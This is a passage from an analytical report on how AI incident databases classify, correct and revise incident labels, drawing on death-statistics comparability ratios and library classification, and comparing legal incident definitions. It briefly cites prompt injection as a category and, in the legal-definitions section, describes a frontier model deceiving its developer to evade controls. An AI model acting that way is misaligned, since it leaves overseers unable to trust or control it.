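The adjudicated records have a weakness too. The reviewer's first, blind label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final label differed in only 553 of the 1,200 records. If the 75% covers all 1,200, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least 347 times. Some of those changes were probably improvements, but with only one reviewer, nobody can tell how many.

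The analysis supports a few modest conclusions. Disclosure of sensitive information is near the top of both the vote and the incident ranking, and its plausible incident ranks run from about first to sixth. Most categories have wider intervals, of ten or more places. Prompt injection, for example, is first in the vote and twelfth in the incident data, but its incident rank could be anywhere from fourth to eighteenth. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by weighted kappa, is 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

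Correcting labels can't close that gap. In *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (RockCyber, 2026), Lambros explains that vulnerability databases record flaws in specific product versions. Prompt injection often has no affected version to list and no patch, so many cases never enter the data.

### Categories without an agreed meaning

Three of the OWASP categories overlap so much that, according to Lambros and Wilson, human reviewers also found them hard to separate:

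- Misinformation, where the output is false or misleading.
- Weaponised abuse, where somebody uses AI as a weapon.
- Cross-modal safety bypass, where the attack works through images, video or audio.

A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits all three definitions. They describe the content, the intent and the medium, so they would work better as three separate questions than as alternative answers to a single question.

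A correction needs a right answer to measure errors against. If the codebook doesn't define one, the adjudicator's preference decides it. Suppose annotators mark psychological harm in 60 of 400 reference records. One adjudicator, who requires a diagnosis or treatment, finds it in 40. Another, who also counts reported distress, finds it in 80. Prediction-powered inference would lower the published share by five percentage points with the first adjudicator's labels and raise it by five with the second's. Both calculations would be correct, and a larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around each estimate without resolving the disagreement over the definition.

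Designers have to settle a category's definition before anyone calculates error rates. If they can't agree on one, they can publish the category's share under each interpretation, or only a broader total that doesn't depend on the disputed boundary.

### What to publish beside a count

A corrected figure is useful only if readers can see what produced it. For the injury example, the published entry could look like this:

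| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Published share | 8.75% of 1,000 records |
| Corrected share and interval | 5%, from 3.1% to 6.9%, by tuned prediction-powered inference |
| Error rates, with counts | Found 16 of 20 injuries; correctly left out 361 of 380 other records |
| Reference sample | 400 random records from the same year, with the adjudication rules and each record's chance of selection |
| Unadjudicated labels | Every annotator's first answer, stored separately from the final one |

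The counts behind the error rates matter because "80% sensitivity" from 20 injuries is much weaker evidence than the same figure from 2,000. The unadjudicated labels let other researchers test a different adjudication rule. Lambros and Wilson do this part well. They released all 1,200 adjudicated records with separate fields for the reviewer's first label, the models' consensus and the final decision, so outsiders can question their results in detail. However, the records don't include the original databases' identifiers, so it is hard to trace a label back to its source.

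Maintainers of a database without a reference sample can still show how much its figures depend on labelling errors. If sensitivity is plausibly between 0.70 and 0.90 and specificity between 0.93 and 0.95, a published share of 8.75% corresponds to a true share between 2.1% and 5.8%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is wide, but including it would let readers know that the published figure is probably too high.

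## How can a scheme change, or be matched to another, without breaking comparison?

Corrections for labelling errors work only while a category keeps its meaning. Few categories do for long, because new kinds of AI system appear, laws change, and designers revise definitions that confuse annotators. Even if a revision improves every label, counts from before and after it may not be comparable.

Categories of AI technique go out of date fastest. For example, a scheme written before transformers would now put most incidents under "other". Sidhu and colleagues call this an open problem in the field, because constantly revising such a scheme would keep it meaningful but break comparison over time.

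Categories that describe what a system does last longer, but they are often too broad. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes CSET's original scheme, which annotators applied to about 100 incidents. One field records whether the system was meant to perceive, decide or act, a question that applies to both chatbots and security robots. But annotators chose "perception" for 66 incidents, "cognition" for 80 and "action" for 57, so a search for any of the three returns more than half the records. Choosing lasting categories therefore doesn't remove the need for revision, because they tend not to separate incidents that users want to tell apart.

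### A library number that changed its meaning

Libraries have faced this problem for over a century. *The Strange Case of Eugenics* (Tennis, 2012) follows one subject through the Dewey Decimal Classification, which libraries use to number and shelve books. The 1911 edition classed eugenics as a biological science, and one of its numbers was 575.6. By the 1950s, Dewey's editors had removed it from the sciences, and later editions place it mostly in the social sciences. The number 575.6 now means the reproductive parts of plants. A library that adopts each edition but never renumbers its old books therefore shelves works on eugenics beside works on plant reproduction.

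"Collocative integrity" is Tennis's term for a scheme's ability to keep works on one subject together as the scheme changes. *Collocative Integrity and Our Many Varied Subjects* measures it with catalogue records from 665 libraries. About 28% of the classification decisions for eugenics books matched a class that Dewey provided for eugenics, compared with 59% for anatomy, a much more stable subject.

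Outdated numbers account for under 2% of the eugenics decisions and 9% of the anatomy ones, so the revisions probably aren't the main cause of that gap. Most of the mismatched eugenics books had numbers outside any class that Dewey offered for the subject, perhaps because cataloguers thought a particular book was really history or biography. The percentages are better evidence that cataloguers disagreed with the scheme about a contested subject than that old numbers scattered the books.

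The reuse of 575.6 is a clearer warning for designers of incident schemes. If they retire category 4.2 and later reuse its code for an unrelated category, software that combines old and new records will merge the two without producing an error.

### Counting the same deaths twice

The best-documented way to measure a break in a series comes from death statistics. In 1999 the United States began classifying deaths under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), after 20 years with the ninth (ICD-9). The number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000. The new revision also changed some rules for choosing one underlying cause when a death certificate lists several.

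Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect by double coding. They took deaths from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes and coded them again under ICD-10, mostly with software. For each cause, they then calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new scheme / deaths assigned to it under the old scheme

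Of the sampled deaths, 17,791 were classified as septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, a ratio of 1.19. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio is only 0.70, because one rule changed. When a certificate lists pneumonia with a condition that commonly leads to it, such as a stroke, the other condition is more often classified under ICD-10 as the underlying cause. Without the ratio, pneumonia deaths would have seemed to fall by about 30% in a single year.

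The CDC, the US public health agency, later published final ratios of 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia, and 0.9852 for heart disease. A ratio close to 1 can still involve many deaths. In the preliminary sample, the ratio for heart disease was 0.9858, but the category lost 8,841 deaths, more than twice as many as septicemia gained. A ratio close to 1 can also result from movements that cancel out. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, although a substantial number of deaths moved in from pneumonia and others moved out to HIV.

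Analysts adjust an old figure by multiplying it by the comparability ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* does this for septicemia. The state recorded 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 and 376 in 1999. The adjustment raises the 1998 figure to 379, so the apparent 19% rise disappears. The department's 95% interval for the adjusted figure, 375.3 to 382.7, is much too narrow for comparing the years, because it reflects only uncertainty in the ratio. Death counts also vary by chance, and the count of 317 could easily have been 35 higher or lower.

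The ratio is meaningful only if the categories match. In *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*, Miniño and Anderson give the example of a published list for ICD-9 that combined accidents with adverse effects of medical care, while the list for ICD-10 separated them. Dividing one total by the other would have mixed a change in the list with a change in the coding, so the statisticians first regrouped the ICD-9 codes to fit the new list. A few new categories had no ICD-9 equivalent, so they have no ratio.

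The choice of which records to double code also matters. The preliminary sample covered 80% of the year's deaths and left out most of those the software had rejected, including many with rare causes. Anderson and colleagues withheld the ratios for causes the sample covered poorly. In the final file, all but 0.9% of the 2,318,212 records have both codes, and the incomplete records remain so that users can check whether leaving them out biases the results. An AI incident database that double coded only its easy records would also get the least reliable ratios for its hardest categories.

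### The same method for AI incidents

Suppose a database has counted psychological harm only when the sources mention a diagnosis or treatment, and its designers decide to also count reported distress. Before the rule changes, annotators label a random sample of, say, 400 existing records under both rules.

| | New rule: yes | New rule: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule: yes | 38 | 2 | 40 |
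| Old rule: no | 14 | 346 | 360 |
| Total | 52 | 348 | 400 |

The ratio is 52/40 = 1.30, so an old annual count of 200 becomes 260. If the next year's count under the new rule is 270, the increase is about 4%, not the 35% implied by the published figures.

That 4% is well within the margin of error. By the usual formula for paired counts, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.09 to 1.54, so the adjusted count could be from 219 to 309. The interval depends on how many labels changed as well as on the totals. If only 30 records had a "yes" under both rules, totals of 40 and 52 would mean 32 changed labels instead of 16, and the interval would widen to 1.02 to 1.66. Designers should therefore publish the whole table beside the ratio.

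People also change some labels when they read a record a second time, even if the rule stays the same. This was less of a problem for the death statisticians because software assigned most of the new codes. In an incident database, a second group of annotators should relabel the same sample under the old rule. If they change nearly as many labels as the group using the new rule, most of the changes made under the new rule are ordinary disagreement.

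### When the ratio stops holding

A ratio averages over the kinds of incident in the sample, so it fails when that mix changes. In the invented sample, suppose 28 of the 40 old cases were scams and 12 involved companion chatbots. The new rule leaves scams at 28 but doubles the chatbot cases to 24, because reports about chatbots often describe distress without a diagnosis. If an earlier year had 190 scams and 10 chatbot cases under the old rule, its adjusted count should be 190 + 20 = 210, but the overall ratio of 52/40 gives 260.

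The CDC gives a similar warning about applying its ratios to groups defined by age, race or sex, because causes of death differ between groups. It recommends the adjusted rates for comparing 1998 with 1999. The mix of AI incidents can change within months, so a ratio from one year's sample is unreliable for records from five years earlier. Designers can sample each period separately, or calculate a ratio for each major kind of incident if the sample contains enough of them (twelve chatbot cases would be too few).

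Adjusting totals by the ratio also doesn't correct the labels on individual records. In the invented sample, the old labels identify only 38 of the 52 cases that count as psychological harm under the new rule, so a researcher who searches the archive for such cases will miss more than a quarter of them. For deaths, *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* uses the 2,296,922 records with both codes to calculate the sensitivity of each category, which ranged from 0.26 to 1.00. Such mismatches can distort comparisons between groups if one group has more records under the old scheme, for example if most self-driving car crashes have old labels and most chatbot cases have new ones.

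The method also fails for a category that had no cases under the old scheme, because calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. And although it makes an old count comparable with a new one, it doesn't correct errors in either. If the new rule leads annotators to mark distress that the sources don't report, the adjusted old count will include the same mistake.

### What has changed in AI incident schemes

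Several AI incident schemes have already changed in ways that could create false trends.

| Change | Possible false trend | Safer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CSET splits "public administration and defence" into three sectors | Public administration shrinks | Add the three sectors together |
| CSET replaces high, medium and low autonomy with levels 1, 2 and 3 | Autonomy falls, if software treats 3 as the highest level | Match high to 1, medium to 2 and low to 3 |
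| The MIT tracker goes from 10 harm categories to 13 | The new harms begin when their categories do | Use the original ten, or relabel every incident |
| MIT's risk list goes from 23 subdomains to 24 | Risks from several interacting AI systems appear suddenly | Use the seven domains |
| The AIID adds tags for AI agents and other systems | Incidents involving agents multiply | Tag a random sample of older records |

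CSET's sectors show how easily a change to a scheme can break comparison. In the original edition, "public administration and defence" accounts for 12 of about 100 incidents. On the AI Incident Database page for the second edition, public administration has 13 of 268 sector labels, or 5%. Adding defence and law enforcement brings the share back to about 12%, but a reader who compared only the first two figures could conclude that governments had become much less prominent. The match is only rough, because the editions cover different sets of incidents and nobody has published a double-coded sample. Some police incidents may also have been in another sector under the original scheme.

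The second edition also introduced CSET's strict definition of AI harm, which only 174 of the 268 sector labels satisfy. A chart that counted all incidents in earlier years but only those meeting the definition in later years would show a fall of about a third, even if nothing about the incidents had changed. The database avoids this by publishing both counts side by side.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative added three harm categories to the original ten in its tracker. One incident can have several types of harm, so the new categories don't have to reduce the counts in the original ten. But the average number of harms per incident will rise, and so will the number of incidents with at least one serious harm. Because software assigns the ratings, relabelling every incident is feasible and would remove the break between old and new ratings, as long as the model and the rest of the prompt stay the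 same.

The new MIT subdomain for multi-agent risks is less of a problem. The count for a neighbouring subdomain may fall as records move to the new one, but the total for the domain that contains both won't change.

The AIID's October 2026 guide is the most likely to produce a false trend, because old records may lack the tags it adds, such as "AI agent systems" and "AI coding assistants". Editors should use these tags for new incidents when the evidence supports them. But under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an editor who changes an old record for an unrelated reason doesn't have to research which systems were involved. Editors add missing tags when the evidence is already clear, when the edit concerns the system, or during a planned audit.

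This saves a small team a lot of work, but it leaves the archive partly converted. Suppose 20 incidents a year involve AI agents, and editors have so far tagged only five of those from 2024. If they tag all 20 from 2026, the count quadruples while the true number stays the same. The converted records also won't be typical, since editors probably return most often to famous incidents and those with lawsuits. The change would be easier to correct for if the new scheme applied to every incident after a known date and to none before it.

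Merging duplicate entries changes counts too, since a company's total rises when editors combine two names for it. Atherton and McGregor therefore ask researchers to record the date of the data they used.

### Rules for changing a scheme

The codebook version stored with each label needs to be correct wherever it appears, but versions can be misnamed. For example, the AIID's page for CSET's original edition calls it the "second edition". Tennis's *Scheme Versioning in the Semantic Web* proposes keeping a separate record for each value in a scheme to manage changes between versions. For an incident category, that record could hold its permanent identifier, each definition it has had, the dates when annotators used each one, and the category that replaced it.

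Designers should never delete an identifier or give it to another category. They can mark the category as retired and leave it searchable. The AI Incident Database (AIID) similarly redirects users from retired identifiers for companies and other entities to the entries that replaced them. Its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) extends the idea to schemes that outsiders want to add. The policy includes unique identifiers for categories and a preference for organisations that will maintain their scheme and keep applying it to new incidents. It would be stronger if it also required a double-coded sample whenever a scheme changes.

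It helps to decide in advance what will trigger a revision. Reasonable triggers are "other" exceeding 10% of recent records (an untested suggestion), agreement on a category falling below the level needed for publication, or a new law that depends on a distinction the scheme doesn't make. Unless the problem is urgent, the revision should take effect on 1 January, so that no annual count mixes two versions.

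Splitting a category is safer than redefining it. ICD-10 replaced a single code for acute heart attacks with six, and anyone who wants the old total can add them up. By contrast, a rule change moved nearly a third of pneumonia deaths to other categories, while the pneumonia category kept its name. Designers could add a category for serious physical danger without injury, such as the guns pointed at the student in the Kenwood case, instead of widening "physical harm" to include it. The old series would continue unchanged, and users who prefer the wider definition could combine the two categories.

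Running both versions on the reference sample also shows whether a small edit, such as a new example, needs a new version number. If the labels barely change, a note in the version history is enough. Otherwise the designers need to double code a larger sample.

Relabelling the archive is better than calculating a ratio when there is enough staff time, because it corrects the individual records as well as the totals. If each label takes three minutes, two people could each label all 1,460 AIID incidents on one facet in a combined 146 hours. At the same rate, the OECD's 18,935 incidents and hazards would take nearly 1,900 hours, so a language model would have to do most of the labelling, with people checking a sample. The old labels should stay in the database so that outsiders can measure what changed.

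Relabelling can also create a false trend. If annotators relabelled the Kenwood case today, they would read the inspector general's findings and record an organisational cause. Incidents from last month have no such findings yet, so organisational causes would seem to be declining. To avoid this, annotators could label every incident using only reports published within a fixed period after it, such as six months, and store later findings separately.

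### What a crosswalk loses

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one scheme to those of another. It works well when several narrow categories map to one broad category, because software only has to add up their counts. Splitting a broad category into narrow ones is much harder. For example, a double-coded sample might suggest that, of 100 records labelled "public administration and defence", 45% belong in law enforcement, 40% in public administration and 15% in defence, but these percentages don't show which category each record belongs in.

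Software that sends every record to the most likely sector would put all 100 in law enforcement. Assigning records at random in the right proportions would give the right totals, but only about 39% of the records would be in the correct sector. The random labels would also erase differences between the sectors. If law enforcement incidents led to loss of liberty much more often than the others, the converted data would show roughly the same rate for all three. The database can avoid these errors by publishing only the broad category, giving estimated totals without labelling individual records, or having the 100 records read again.

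Some schemes have no crosswalk because they classify different aspects of an incident, as the MIT and OECD schemes do in the Kenwood case. No table can convert a robustness failure into a type of harm, since such a failure can cause many types of harm or none.

Databases also differ in which incidents they admit, which makes them harder to compare. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object that the AIAAIC repository includes smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which no AI application caused. Even with a perfect crosswalk for environmental harm, AIAAIC would contain cases that a stricter database never collected.

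Researchers could test a crosswalk with little extra work by using incidents that appear in both databases, since these already have labels from each. They could match a few hundred and count how often each category in one database is applied to the same incidents as each category in the other. Incidents that appear in both tend to be widely reported, so the results might not hold for obscure ones, but this would still be more reliable than matching categories by name.

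### One standard or several?

Agarwal and Nene propose a single standard schema of 26 public fields for incident databases. Only five of those fields exist in both the AIID and AIAAIC: the identifier, title, date, developer and deployer. Six exist in neither, including severity and cause. The comparison understates what the AIID offers, because it covers only the database's own fields, not the sectors and harms in schemes such as CSET's, and because the AIID now has a field for the systems involved. Still, databases that share so few fields are hard to compare. The OECD's common reporting framework has a similar aim across countries.

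A shared list of fields doesn't guarantee consistent labels. Agarwal and Nene's causes of failure include "AI misconfiguration", such as misconfigured resource settings, and "human-related AI errors", such as oversight errors. An incident in which an engineer enters the wrong setting and doesn't check it fits both. Even if every country adopted these categories, annotators could label the same incident differently.

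The AIID hosts several classification schemes for the same set of records. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, argues that reasonable people can have good grounds for classifying an incident differently, so the database shouldn't present one classification as the truth. Sidhu and colleagues also see value in multiple taxonomies, because they answer different questions. But they think conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction, since definitions determine legal obligations.

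Applying several schemes to the same records also lets researchers calculate how the schemes' categories correspond, because each record that two schemes cover is already coded under both. This works only if the schemes continue to cover the same records. When the AIID launched CSET's scheme in 2021, the scheme covered every incident in the database. By 2024 the second edition covered fewer than a third, so most records had no codes from it to compare with another scheme's.

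A common standard wouldn't remove the need for double coding either. The ICD is about as close to a world standard as any classification, and its tenth revision still caused a break in the American series. But a standard can make one careful double-coding study useful to many databases. The case for a common standard is strongest for the basic facts needed to match records, such as identifiers, dates and organisations, and weaker for causes and intangible harms.

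### Legal definitions as a test

Laws are a good test case because jurisdictions won't all adopt a database's preferred definition. Sidhu and colleagues compare the rules as of mid-2026. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Its definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, and, outside testing, a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

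The table applies these definitions, and those of two databases, to three events, ignoring where each took place.

| Event | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's diagnostic AI misses a disease and the patient dies | Incident | Incident | Serious incident | Not covered, unless a frontier model was out of control |
| A frontier model deceives its developer in the way SB 53 describes, but nobody is hurt | Issue, or incident if it was near harm | Hazard | Not covered | Critical safety incident |
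| Police handcuff a student after a false gun alert | Incident | Incident | Possibly, if it breached fundamental rights law | Not covered |

Neither legal category contains the other, so no crosswalk can convert one into the other. Mapping the EU's definition to the OECD's is easier, because the two list similar harms but the EU sets a higher threshold for most of them. Most of the incidents that the Act classes as serious would therefore count as OECD incidents, but many OECD incidents wouldn't meet the Act's threshold.

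The deadlines depend on further details. Under the AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Under SB 53, it has 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A database that recorded only whether an incident was reportable would be little use for checking whether a company met its deadline.

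A better approach is to record the facts on which the legal definitions depend and let software derive each legal category under a dated version of the law. For example, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. If a database had recorded casualties and damage, software could have applied that definition without anyone rereading the reports. The final version adopted California's definition, which also depends on whether a developer had lost control of a model or the model had deceived the developer. If nobody had recorded that, annotators would have had to go back to the sources.

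Some parts of the definitions also require a legal judgement. Annotators working from news reports can't reliably decide whether a company breached fundamental rights law or whether catastrophic risk "materially increased". They can leave the field at "not reported" until a regulator or court reaches that conclusion, then record it with the date and source.
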